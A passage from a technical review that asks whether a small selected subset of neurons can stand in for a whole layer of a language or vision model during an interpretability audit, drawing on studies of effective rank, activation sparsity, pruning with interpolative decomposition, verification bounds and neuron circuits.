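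717 neurons might still preserve the model's behaviour, because singular directions are ordered by variance and the later layers may depend on directions with little variance. Suppose an output has three perpendicular directions with variances 100, 10 and 1, and the later layers use only the third. Adding directions in order of variance recovers nothing until the third is added, though the third alone would be enough. A search that used the loss to choose directions might find a much smaller subspace than 95.3 percent. Arora and colleagues found small subject–verb circuits in Llama, which suggests that a particular behaviour might need fewer directions still.

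The 99 percent threshold is also stricter at some sites than at others. If zeroing a site raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.10, recovering 99 percent of that increase leaves the loss 0.001 above the original. If zeroing raises it to 10.00, the same threshold allows an increase of 0.08. Zeroing the residual stream removes everything computed up to that layer, while zeroing one MLP output leaves the rest of the stream in place. The test is therefore probably much stricter for the MLP output, and a smaller subspace there might be enough for a less strict audit.

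### Hidden activations and sparsity

Wang and colleagues also plotted the effective rank of the hidden activations, but their loss experiment covered only the other three sites. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, tested how many hidden activations a model can do without. For each token, they kept just enough of the largest activations by absolute value to reach a chosen share of the summed absolute values, and set the rest to zero. They did this in every layer at once and looked for the largest fraction they could zero while keeping 99 percent of the model's average accuracy on nine tasks.

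Llama-3.1-8B tolerated 52 percent zeroing, and its instruction-tuned version tolerated 62 percent. Larger models generally tolerated more, with 74 percent for Gemma3-27B and 84 percent for its instruction-tuned version. The hidden activations tolerated more zeroing than the inputs to the MLP or either of the two weighted sums inside it.

This is a fairly demanding test of behaviour, but it gives little evidence about a fixed subset, because the rule makes a new choice of neurons for every token. In Llama, it keeps about 6,900 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer. If it chose a random 48 percent each time, only about 20 neurons in the layer would never have been kept after ten tokens. Real choices are not random, and some neurons may be dispensable on almost all text. But a layer can be sparse on each token and still have almost no redundancy between its columns, as in the earlier example of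 20 mutually exclusive features.

The tolerable fraction also depends on the task. In LLaDA-8B, which writes text by gradually filling in a masked sequence, it ranged from 51 percent on one reasoning benchmark to 83 percent on another. The set of kept neurons also changed steadily as the model filled in the sequence, so the neurons that mattered at the first step poorly predicted which ones mattered later.

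Szatkowski and colleagues also found that effective rank, as a share of a layer's width, falls as models get larger. They computed the rank separately for each batch of text and averaged the results, so their numbers are not comparable with those for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream. As with a small calibration set, the rank cannot exceed the number of tokens, so a batch of 2,000 tokens cannot have a rank above 14 percent of a Llama layer's width. If batches have similar numbers of tokens, this limit alone will tend to lower the percentage for wider layers, so part of the apparent trend could come from the method.

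One comparison within the study avoids this problem. Gate activations, the sums after the smooth function, had about the same effective rank as the hidden activations, but the models tolerated much less zeroing of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the limit was 28 percent for gate activations and 52 percent for hidden activations. So effective rank did not predict how much of a layer the model could do without, even when the same researchers measured both.

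### When random neurons are enough

A random tenth of the neurons captures at least a tenth of the variance on average, since each chosen neuron reconstructs itself. It can capture far more if the neurons are redundant, which leaves less room for a selection rule to improve on random choice.

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2022), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, found image classifiers in which randomly selected neurons can reconstruct the last hidden layer almost perfectly. They drew random "chunks" of neurons from that layer, used linear regression to rebuild the whole layer from each chunk, and scored the result by R², the share of the layer's variance that the regression explains. An R² of 1 means zero reconstruction error.

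| Task | Neurons in the layer | Chunk size at which R² comes close to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Odd or even handwritten digits | 512 | about 50 |
| Photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 512 | about 100 |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 1,024 | about 200 |

The small errors that remained were almost uncorrelated between neurons, so they looked like independent noise. Doimo and colleagues conclude that the layer contains many "clones", groups of neurons that carry the same information. When all neurons in the layer outside a chunk were set to zero, without retraining, the chunk still classified the training images almost perfectly, and its error on new images was close to that of a whole network whose last layer was the same size as the chunk.

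In such a layer, a selection rule might reach the same accuracy with fewer neurons, but it can barely improve accuracy when 20 percent of the neurons are selected. If an auditor chose neurons by pivoted QR and found a tiny error, the result would show that the layer is redundant, but not whether pivoted QR is a good way to choose neurons.

Clones appeared only when the network was wide enough, was trained until it made no errors on the training images, and was trained with weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, the reconstruction errors stayed correlated, which means the chunks were missing real structure. The same happened with ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Even with 8,192 neurons in its last layer, four times the usual number, the network misclassified about 8 percent of its training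 images, and a random half of the neurons could not reconstruct all the relevant variation.

### Similar geometry from a tenth of the neurons

*Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) reports much more redundancy in ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet, but it uses different tests. One is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar pairs of inputs are in the activations of each of two sets of neurons, then compares the two patterns of similarity. A score of 1 means that the patterns are the same up to scale. In a ResNet50 with adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, a random 10 percent of the last-layer neurons had a CKA above 0.9 with the full layer. With ordinary training, a larger share was needed to reach the same score.

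A CKA of 0.9 is much weaker evidence that a subset represents the whole layer than an R² of 0.9. Suppose each of 2,048 neurons is the sum of one shared signal with variance 0.2 and its own independent signal with variance 1. A random subset of 205 neurons then has a CKA of about 0.93 with the whole layer, because CKA gives most weight to the strongest direction, and every neuron contains the shared signal. But a linear reconstruction from those 205 neurons captures only about 25 percent of the layer's variance, because it recovers the shared signal and loses almost everything specific to the other 1,843 neurons. High CKA does show some redundancy, since uncorrelated neurons with equal variance would score only 0.32 at this subset size, but it doesn't show that the chosen neurons represent what the others represent.

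The second test trained a new linear classifier on the chosen neurons for a different set of images. With ordinary training, 20 percent of ResNet50's last layer came within 5 percent of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The share of neurons needed depended heavily on the task. To keep 90 percent of the full layer's accuracy, Nanda and colleagues could discard 90 percent of the neurons for CIFAR-10 or for breeds of cats and dogs, but only 50 percent for CIFAR-100 and 20 percent for species of flowers. CKA was nearly the same on all these datasets, so it did not indicate how many neurons each task needed.

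This test measures whether the information is available, but does not show that the original network would work with the chosen neurons alone. For small subsets, classifiers trained on random neurons did worse than classifiers trained on the same number of top principal components, the directions that preserve the most variance possible. Above about 20 percent of the layer, the two were close. Beyond that point, a method that selects neurons to preserve variance would therefore have little room to improve on random choice, at least as measured by these tasks.

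Average accuracy also hid large losses in particular classes. Accuracy was nearly uniform across classes with all the neurons, but as Nanda and colleagues removed neurons, a few classes lost much more than the rest. With very few neurons, the classifier gave nearly the same answer for every input. They confirmed the pattern with the Gini index, a measure of inequality. This is a serious weakness for a safety audit, because a subset that retains 90 percent of average accuracy could have lost most of its ability to recognise one category, and that category could be the one the auditor is looking for.

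### When the choice of neurons matters

A smaller experiment compares selected and random neurons directly. In *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026) reduced each activation to its sign, so that every input produces a pattern of pluses and minuses. Dropping neurons merges patterns that differ only in those neurons. Their criterion, mapping entropy, gives each merged pattern the average frequency of its group and measures how far the result is from the original frequencies. If a subset merges two patterns that occur 30 and 10 percent of the time, each now counts as 20 percent. They searched for the subset with the smallest total discrepancy, without using the correct answers or the network's weights.

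In networks with a single hidden layer of 30 neurons, the selected subsets usually beat random ones on two classification tasks when the subsets were small. The advantage on a synthetic task was clear with 8 or 12 neurons, smaller with 15 and 18, and almost gone with 22. When the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, the advantage was clearest with 3 to 12 neurons. Random choice also did worst for small subsets in the ResNet50 comparison with principal components. An auditor who can read only 5 percent of a layer is in the range where selection could help, but networks of 30 neurons are weak evidence about layers of 14,336. The study also doesn't compare mapping entropy with column subset selection, so it shows that the choice of neurons can matter, but not that low linear reconstruction error is the right basis for choosing them.

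The synthetic task also shows how a good subset can mislead an auditor. Half of the 30 neurons had weights concentrated on a few neighbouring inputs, and the other half had weights that alternated in sign across many inputs. Once Mele and colleagues readjusted the output threshold, either half could separate the two classes by itself. Late in training, the selected subsets of 10 or more neurons consisted almost entirely of alternating neurons. Such a subset preserves the network's accuracy, but an auditor who read only those neurons would miss the network's second way of doing the task.

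In language models, removing random neurons can look harmless because most neurons matter little for a given test. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that masking a random 15 percent of neurons left performance nearly unchanged in most cases, while masking selected groups of less than 2 percent caused clear damage. In a more extreme example from *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), masking three critical neurons in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct raised perplexity from single digits to tens of thousands. A random sample of a tenth of the neurons would include all three only about once in a thousand draws.

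These experiments removed neurons without rebuilding them from the others, so the critical neurons may still be predictable from the rest. But the experiments do show that testing a layer by removing neurons at random can give false reassurance. A test that removes a random 15 percent of the neurons will miss all three critical ones about 61 percent of the time.

### Why vision and language give different answers

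Layers are most redundant when their task is simple. The last layer of an image classifier only has to separate the classes, and with enough training its activations can collapse toward one point per class. With ten classes, those points vary in at most nine dimensions once we subtract their average, so many small subsets of a 512-neuron layer can reconstruct nearly all of its activations. ImageNet's thousand classes could take up to 999 dimensions, which leaves much less redundancy in the 2,048 neurons that ResNet50 usually has in this layer.

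Llama's middle layers have to carry a lot of information, because the model chooses each next token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 and these layers also hold information the model will use at later tokens. Llama's MLP outputs have a high effective rank, which we would expect if many features were spread evenly in superposition. However, a layer with one independent feature per dimension would also have a high effective rank.

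The networks with clones also fitted their training images perfectly, whereas a language model trained on trillions of tokens does not come close to predicting every next token. Redundancy depends on width too, even within one type of network. Nanda and colleagues compared versions of ResNet50 and found that redundancy gradually disappeared as the last layer got narrower. With only 8 neurons, nearly all of them were necessary.

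Part of the contrast comes from the tests. The vision studies often require only 90 percent of the full accuracy on a task with a few dozen classes, while the Llama experiment requires 99 percent of the loss on general text. The vision results also concern the neurons themselves, while the Llama results concern directions in the MLP's output. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributes. The layer's position is unlikely to explain the whole contrast, because Nanda and colleagues found that accuracy also levelled off after a small share of the neurons in intermediate layers of ResNet50.

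## Pruning and verification experiments that rebuild neurons from other neurons

Removing a neuron does less damage if the next layer's weights are adjusted to compensate. Many of the experiments above did not adjust those weights, so they could not show whether the remaining neurons still contained what the model needed. Some pruning methods, which shrink trained networks to save computation, do adjust the weights, so they test more directly whether a subset of neurons can preserve a model's behaviour.

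### Folding the coefficients into the next layer

Chee, Damle and colleagues (2022) built a pruning method on the interpolative decomposition in *Model Preserving Compression for Neural Networks*. They run the network on unlabelled inputs, record a layer's activations after the nonlinearity, and use pivoted QR to find the set J and the coefficients T. They then delete the neurons outside J and replace the outgoing weights W with TW, which leaves an ordinary network with a narrower layer.

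This works because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so computing the whole layer and keeping k neurons gives the same values as computing only those k. The same is true in Llama, where each neuron depends only on its own two weighted sums.

Mixes of neurons lack this property. Suppose one ReLU neuron receives x and another receives −x. The sum of their activations is |x|, which no single ReLU neuron can compute from x, so the network still needs both neurons to compute it. A singular vector usually mixes all the neurons in a layer, so a network that kept only the top k singular vectors would still have to compute every neuron.

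In image networks, Chee and colleagues apply the method to channels. A channel applies the same weights at every position in an image, so its column has one entry for each position in each image. They next shrink the layer with the lowest ratio of estimated pruning error to computation saved. They then recalculate the ratios for later layers, because pruning a layer changes how well later ones compress.

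### A guarantee for new inputs

For a network with one hidden layer and one output, Chee and colleagues also bound the pruned network's error on new inputs. Let R be the original network's average squared error and D the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs. The pruned network's average squared error is then at most

(√R + √D)².

The bound on D has two terms. The first is proportional to the square of the decomposition's relative error, so it shrinks as the auditor keeps more neurons. The second accounts for the chance that the calibration inputs are unrepresentative. It falls roughly as 1/√n for n inputs, but grows with the size of the coefficients in T and the number of weights in the original layer.

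The sampling term is very large. For a layer with 784 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the bound falls below the one for a network that always outputs zero only with about 2 billion calibration inputs, even with the theorem's unspecified constant set to 1. Chee and colleagues think the term is probably loose, because it comes from a result about all networks of that size, while their method only chooses among existing neurons. Their experiments used 1,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for ImageNet.

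### Agreement with the original network

In the main experiment, Chee and colleagues halved the computation of VGG-16, an image classifier, on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. They measured accuracy as well as agreement, which is the share of test images on which the pruned and original networks give the same answer. They fine-tuned, or further trained, some of the pruned networks for the number of epochs (passes through the training data) given in the table.

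| Network | Accuracy | Agreement with original | Epochs of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolative decomposition | 93.3% | 97.3% | 60 |
| Interpolative decomposition plus a low-rank method | 93.4% | 95.9% | 0 |
| Magnitude pruning (smallest weights removed) | 93.6% | 93.2% | 200 |
| Independently trained network of full size | 93.6% | 93.0% | 160 |

The four networks have almost the same accuracy but differ in how often their predictions match the original network's. The original gets about 640 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images wrong. After 200 epochs of fine-tuning, the magnitude-pruned network disagrees with the original on about 685 images, almost as many as the independently trained network, which disagrees on about 700. The network pruned by interpolative decomposition disagrees on about 270.

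Agreement with the original model is a better measure than accuracy for an audit because the auditor wants to know what one particular model does, including its mistakes. A substitute that made the same number of mistakes on different images would have the same accuracy, but studying it could mislead the auditor about the original. The two measures can also rank networks in opposite orders, as they did on ImageNet. A version of VGG-16 pruned with AMC had 70.5 percent accuracy and 76.0 percent agreement. A version made with the interpolative decomposition and LRank, the low-rank method, had 68.8 percent accuracy but 85.7 percent agreement, without fine-tuning.

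The 97.3 percent figure does not isolate the effect of choosing good channels, because the network also had 60 epochs of fine-tuning. A method can reach high agreement without choosing channels at all. LRank inserts extra layers and doesn't pick out any neurons for an auditor to read, yet on ImageNet it alone reached 90.4 percent agreement after ten epochs. Adding the interpolative decomposition raised this only to 90.9 percent.

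Removing 29 percent of the channels from every layer is enough to halve a convolutional network's computation, because the computation in each layer is proportional to its input channels times its output channels. An auditor would still have 71 percent of the channels to read. Some networks allow much larger cuts. Chee and colleagues removed 95 percent of the computation from a network that predicts how strongly small molecules bind to proteins, with no significant loss of accuracy and no fine-tuning. If the cuts were uniform, about 22 percent of the channels would remain.

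### From image networks to language models

*STAT* extends this method to transformers, including Llama-2 7B, which has 11,008 hidden neurons per layer. Pivoted QR is slow on layers this wide, so STAT divides the neurons into groups, chooses some from each, and combines the choices. It also adds a second correction for deep networks. After pruning the earlier layers, it reruns the calibration texts through the model and recalculates the outgoing weights by least squares, so that each layer also corrects for errors from the layers before it.

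Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *MoDeGPT*, arrive at the same outgoing weights from the Nyström approximation, which approximates a symmetric matrix using some of its columns. They apply it to C = AᵀA, the table of inner products between neurons. For a chosen set J, the best outgoing weights are

W̃ = (C_JJ)⁺ C_J W,

where C_J holds the rows of C for the chosen neurons and C_JJ the block where their rows and columns cross. The first two factors multiply to give T, so this is TW again. In attention, by contrast, no nonlinearity separates the value matrix from the output matrix. There Lin and colleagues use singular vectors, which give the lowest possible error.

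Lin and colleagues choose the k neurons with the highest ridge leverage scores. A neuron's score falls when other neurons duplicate it, so two near-copies can both rank low, and the method may drop both and lose what they share. A related problem is that the choice depends on λ. In the example with neurons n1 to n4, the method picks n4 and n3 when λ = 0.5, which leaves a squared error of 11.52, although the best pairs leave only 1. When λ = 10, it picks one of those best pairs, n3 and n1. The method's error bound also depends on the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue of C, so the bound is weakest for layers with nearly redundant neurons.

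The method still works well by pruning standards. The table shows perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after Lin and colleagues compressed both the MLPs and the attention without fine-tuning.

| Parameters removed | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.12 | 4.57 |
| 10% | 5.48 | 4.83 |
| 20% | 6.16 | 5.29 |
| 30% | 7.51 | 6.10 |
| 40% | 8.41 | 6.95 |
| 50% | 11.88 | 8.95 |

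Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Removing 30 percent of the 7B model lowers that probability from about 20 percent to 13 percent, a large change for an auditor who needs the smaller model to behave like the original.

*STAT* reports a perplexity of 5.62 after removing about 7 percent of the same model's parameters, and 6.43 after removing 13 percent. These results look worse, but *STAT* uses general web text for calibration, while Lin and colleagues used other articles from WikiText-2. When they compressed the 70B model by 30 percent, calibrating on instructions instead of WikiText-2 raised its perplexity from 4.89 to 5.73 but improved its average score on a set of tasks from 65.5 to 66.8 percent. Perplexity on one collection of text is therefore a poor basis for comparing two ways of choosing neurons.

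How many neurons to keep in each layer also matters. Removing 30 percent from every layer of the 7B model gave a perplexity of 9.06. Lin and colleagues lowered the perplexity to 7.51 by pruning layers more heavily the less they change their input, removing up to 82 percent of the parameters from some layers. An auditor who can read only a fixed number of neurons might likewise do better to read more in some layers than in others.

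### Selection and compensation

A pruned model may work well because the method chose good neurons or because the new weights compensate for poor choices. An auditor reads only the chosen neurons, so results that depend mostly on compensation are weak evidence for reading those neurons in particular.

*CORP* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) ranks neurons by the average square of their activations times the size of their outgoing weights. It uses ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients, to predict the dropped neurons from the kept ones plus a constant, and folds the result into the outgoing weights. Zhang and Yang tested the method on DeiT, a family of image-classification transformers, by removing half of the MLP neurons without fine-tuning.

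| Model | Parameters | Original accuracy | Accuracy with half the MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 6 million | 72.0% | 55.4% |
| DeiT-Small | 22 million | 79.7% | 69.4% |
| DeiT-Base | 87 million | 81.7% | 72.2% |
| DeiT-Large | 304 million | 84.6% | 82.1% |
| DeiT-Huge | 632 million | 85.0% | 84.1% |

The larger models are much more redundant. The benefit of compensation is clearest in DeiT-Huge after Zhang and Yang removed 70 percent of its MLP neurons and 70 percent of the dimensions that attention uses to compare tokens. Accuracy was 43.8 percent without compensation and 75.4 percent with it. Both versions keep the same neurons, so the adjusted weights account for the whole difference.

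Even so, the compensation does not rebuild the dropped neurons accurately. After pruning removed half of each part of DeiT-Large, compensation recovered only 47 percent of the lost MLP energy on images that Zhang and Yang had not used for fitting. Accuracy fell only from 84.6 to 80.3 percent. Classifying ordinary images evidently required little of the other 53 percent, so a subset can preserve much of a model's behaviour even when the reconstruction error is large.

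Language models appear to tolerate less pruning than vision models. When Zhang and Yang removed 30 percent of the MLP neurons from the language model OPT-1.3B, its perplexity rose from 14.6 to 19.4. The vision model DeiT-Huge lost only 0.3 points of accuracy when they removed 30 percent of both its MLP neurons and its attention dimensions. However, perplexity and accuracy are not directly comparable, and OPT-1.3B is an older model that is small by current standards.

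*COEC* (Yu, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compares selection and compensation in larger language models. It tests two kinds of compensation with each of three existing scores for ranking neurons. Wanda-sp multiplies the size of a neuron's outgoing weights by the size of its activations, FLAP by their variance, and RCPU by both. Each cell in the table gives the perplexity with the score's usual compensation, then with the new method. Each model has lost 30 percent of its MLP neurons and of its attention groups.

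| Score and its usual compensation | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda-sp, none | 14.35 → 10.89 | 15.15 → 13.26 | 13.90 → 9.64 | 6.02 → 5.17 |
| FLAP, a constant | 11.89 → 10.86 | 8.82 → 7.98 | 6.85 → 6.71 | 5.29 → 5.25 |
| RCPU, one rotation and a scale | 11.57 → 10.91 | 7.98 → 7.63 | 7.03 → 6.74 | 5.23 → 5.21 |

With the new compensation, the choice of score matters much more in Qwen2.5-14B than in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama-3.1-8B it makes almost no difference, since all three perplexities are within 0.05 of each other. In Qwen2.5-14B, the neurons that Wanda-sp selects give a perplexity of 13.26, compared with 7.63 for those that RCPU selects. All three scores rate each neuron separately, so the comparison does not show whether pivoted QR or another method that accounts for duplication among neurons would choose better.

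The new compensation rotates the kept outgoing weights on both sides and rescales their singular values, rather than predicting dropped neurons from kept ones. Yu and colleagues restrict the changes this way because they found that ordinary least squares can overfit a small calibration set and generalise unreliably. In a Llama-3.1-8B layer that keeps 70 percent of its neurons, least squares sets about 41 million outgoing weights from 128 sequences of text. But Lin and colleagues got good results with least squares from the same number of sequences, so the evidence is mixed. The risk of overfitting is another reason for an auditor to measure reconstruction error on fresh text.

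### Redundant weights and redundant activations

Some methods look for redundancy in the weights instead of the activations. CURing, for example, compresses language models by applying a CUR decomposition to their weight matrices. But neurons with redundant weights need not have redundant activations. The ReLU neurons that receive x and −x have weights of 1 and −1, which are multiples of each other, but their activations are never positive at the same time, so neither is a multiple of the other. Conversely, two neurons that take different inputs have independent weights, but their activations can be identical if those inputs are always equal.

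Chau and colleagues, whose verification work treats a subset of neurons as a basis for the whole layer, compared choosing and combining neurons by their activations with doing so by their incoming weights. They tested both methods on a handwritten-digit classifier with five hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Using activations generally preserved accuracy better, but weights can support guarantees for all inputs, while activations describe only the recorded inputs.

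### A basis of neurons for verification

Formal verification of an image classifier typically aims to prove that no small change to an image can alter the classifier's answer. Chau and colleagues bound the difference between the outputs of their smaller network and the original so that a proof about the smaller network also holds for the original. If the smaller network's highest score exceeds every other score by more than twice the bound, the original must give the same answer.

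Suppose that, on every input in some set, each dropped neuron's activation is within ε of the linear combination that replaces it. The outgoing weights multiply this error, and each later layer can multiply it again. For a network with L layers, the difference between the outputs is at most

b(1 − aᴸ⁻¹) / (1 − a), with a = λ(‖W‖ + η) and b = λ‖W‖ε.

Here λ is the steepest slope of the nonlinearity (1 for ReLU), ‖W‖ measures the size of the weights, and η measures how much the replacements add to the kept neurons' outgoing weights. When a is greater than 1, the bound grows exponentially with depth. With ‖W‖ = 10, η close to 0 and five layers, an error of 0.01 per neuron gives a bound of about 111, which would be useless for a classifier whose two highest scores differ by 5.

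Chau and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is not yet very practical, and they did not use it to verify any network. The bound also requires an ε that holds for every input the proof covers. An ε computed from a finite set of images is guaranteed only for those images, so proving a property for a whole region would require a separate proof that the replacements stay accurate there.

Their experiments measured accuracy instead, on networks much smaller than current language models. Classifiers of handwritten digits and of clothing with three hidden layers of 100 neurons kept fairly stable accuracy until about 60 percent of the neurons were removed. The accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network with three layers of 2,500 neurons was less stable. Digit classifiers with four layers of at least 400 neurons could lose 80 percent of them without a significant drop in accuracy.

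Keeping the neurons with the largest variance worked almost as well here as repeatedly eliminating the neuron whose removal increased the reconstruction error least, even though the variance rule ignored duplication between neurons. The elimination rule was more accurate for digits and clothing but slightly less accurate on CIFAR-10. On one digit network, it took 47 seconds on average, compared with 1 second for the variance rule. As in Llama-3.1-8B, reweighting seems to have made up for much of the difference in selection.

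The procedure for repairing a reduced network may be the most useful idea for an auditor. When the reduced and original networks give different answers for an image, Chau and colleagues restore dropped neurons until the answers match. One version tries every dropped neuron and restores the one that helps most. In networks that had lost half of their neurons, this usually took one or two restorations per image. An auditor could start with a small subset of neurons, look for inputs on which the reduced model behaves differently, and add the neurons that correct it to the list to audit. The auditor would then be choosing neurons for their effect on behaviour, including behaviour too rare to influence the average reconstruction error.

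### A bound that does not depend on width

In *Width-Independent Compressibility of Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Wang and Ziyin (2026) choose neurons without recording activations. They treat each neuron's activation as a function of the network's inputs and use the weights to calculate its value and derivatives at a single point. These numbers form the neuron's column, in place of recorded activations. If a few columns can rebuild the rest, the same combinations of the corresponding neurons closely match the whole layer near that point.

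For d inputs and derivatives up to order k, each column has

(d + k)! / (d! k!)

entries, and the layer never needs more neurons than this, however wide it was originally. With two inputs and derivatives up to order 6, for example, 28 neurons are enough. In the theorem, the error shrinks by a constant factor with each additional order, apart from a slowly growing term, provided that the inputs stay within a certain distance of the chosen point. The proof selects the block of the table with the largest volume, which keeps every coefficient between −1 and 1. An exact search for that block is infeasible even for modest layers, so the experiments use pivoted QR.

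Wang, Wang and Ziyin tested the method on five networks trained to reproduce a formula with two inputs, each with three hidden layers of 512 neurons. They looked for the smallest width at which the squared error rose by no more than 5 percent. The median width was 28 neurons per layer, which cut the number of parameters by a factor of 304 without fine-tuning. The method worked even though all five networks violated the distance condition required for the theorem's guarantee.

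Unlike the guarantees based on a calibration set, this theorem covers every input in a region. A neuron that barely activates on the recorded texts still has derivatives, so the method can't treat it as zero. That would help find rare behaviour, but the bound is practical only for networks with very few inputs. Common image datasets have an estimated 10 to 50 dimensions, and matching derivatives up to order 5 could then require from 3,003 to about 3.5 million neurons. An MLP layer in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 inputs, so even second derivatives give a limit of 8.4 million neurons for a layer that has only 14,336. The theorem also requires a smooth nonlinearity, which rules out ReLU.

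### Kept neurons take on new roles

Folding T into the next layer preserves outputs by changing how the kept neurons affect that layer. In the example with neurons n1 to n4, suppose the next layer has one unit that sums all four activations, each with weight 1. If we keep n3 and n1, we rebuild n2 as n3 − n1. The outgoing weight of n3 then rises from 1 to 2, and that of n1 falls from 1 to 0. The output is still 8 on the first token and 6 on the second.

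Ablating n1 would halve the original network's output on the first token, from 8 to 4, but it changes nothing in the pruned network. An auditor who tested n1 in the pruned network would wrongly conclude that the original model does not use it. Auditors therefore have to run causal tests on the chosen neurons in the original network, even if the pruned one gives nearly identical answers.

Keeping the more readable pair, n1 and n2, each with an outgoing weight of 2, produces exactly the same outputs, so comparing outputs gives no reason to prefer that pair. The experiments on trained networks have the same limitation because they measured accuracy, agreement, perplexity and numerical error, none of which depends on whether a person can describe the kept neurons.

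The language-model experiments also kept far more neurons than an auditor could read. Keeping 70 percent of the MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B leaves about 321,000. Choi and colleagues' expert needed 3.6 minutes per neuron, and at that rate reading them all would take about 19,000 hours. The published results for Llama stop at 50 percent compression, where the 7B model's perplexity has more than doubled, so they give little reason to expect that 5 percent of the neurons could preserve the model's general behaviour.

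Testing readability directly would take fairly little work. One could choose neurons by pivoted QR, by a pruning score and at random, then compare how well automatic descriptions predict the activations of each set. Even if the chosen neurons scored well, the auditor would still need to know whether the properties that matter appear in single neurons.

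## Whether single neurons are readable units

Column subset selection returns only neurons, so it helps an auditor only if people can say what single neurons mean. For several years, most interpretability researchers doubted that they could. An article in the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons. Research from 2026 suggests that neurons are easier to interpret than this, but mainly at their strongest activations and in later layers.

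### What sparse probes found

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* limited each probe to k neurons and varied k. If a probe does well with k = 1, a single neuron tracks the property closely. If it needs a larger k, the information is spread across several neurons. Gurnee and coauthors tested more than 100 properties in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

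The early-layer neurons that respond to many unrelated phrases worked in combination. For example, several of them together identified "social security", though none responded only to that phrase. Based on the weights, the first quarter of the MLP layers appeared to use much more superposition than the rest, including the middle layers, where some neurons seemed dedicated to a single property. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per property.

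A probe can test only for properties that someone has labelled. If a neuron is active on every French text but also on many other texts, it may be polysemantic, or it may represent something broader than French. The paper therefore does not call any neuron definitely monosemantic. Probes also measure correlation, so a neuron can score well even if the model does not use it.

### Two hundred neurons for verb agreement

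Arora and colleagues started from a behaviour instead of a list of properties. They gave Llama-3.1-8B pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The parents" and "The parent", which call for "are" and "is". They measured m, the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the other form. For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 others to test it.

The direct way to measure a neuron's effect is to replace its activation on one sentence with its activation on the other and run the model again. Llama has too many neurons for this, so attribution methods estimate all the effects together from derivatives. If neuron v has activation v(x) on the original sentence and v(x′) on its partner, the estimate is

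(v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v,

where the derivative ∂m/∂v is the rate at which m changes with v. The estimate is exact only if this rate is constant. Suppose m = v², and v is 2 on the original sentence and 0 on its partner. The true effect is 4, but the derivative at v = 2 is 4, so the estimate is 8. Integrated gradients averages the derivative along the path from 0 to 2. The average is 2, which gives the correct answer, but Arora and colleagues needed ten passes through the model to approximate it.

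Their preferred method, relevance patching (RelP), needs only one pass. When it computes derivatives, it treats parts of the model's nonlinear functions as constants and halves the derivative wherever the model multiplies two computed quantities. In the example, v² is v times v, so halving the derivative also gives 4. The researchers then keep the neurons with the highest scores and test them in the original model.

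They test the circuit, C, for faithfulness, with every other neuron fixed at its average, and for completeness, with only the circuit fixed. If M is the intact model, ∅ is the model with all the neurons fixed, and m is an average over the test sentences, then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

completeness = (m(M without C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

A perfect circuit has a completeness of 0, despite the metric's name. Suppose m is 5 in the intact model, 1 with every neuron fixed, 4.8 with only the circuit active, and 1.4 with only the circuit fixed. Faithfulness is then 0.95 and completeness is 0.1. Measuring completeness detects backup mechanisms. If a network has two separate ways of doing a task, as in the synthetic example from Mele and colleagues, a circuit containing only one of them can be perfectly faithful even though the network still works without it.

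With RelP, about 200 neurons (0.04 percent of the model's neurons, or about six per layer) came close to a perfect score on both tests, so circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of SAE features. With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were somewhat larger than the SAE ones, so the attribution method partly explains why neurons had looked worse. Earlier comparisons had also represented neurons with MLP outputs, whose circuits are about 100 times larger.

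Verb agreement in short template sentences is a narrow test, and attention continues to work normally while the neurons are fixed. Arora and colleagues also studied a harder question, the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used attribution to find 257 neurons, picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. This shows that some neurons in the circuit are readable and affect the answer, but the researchers chose the 23 by hand, so it doesn't show what share of the 257 an auditor could read.

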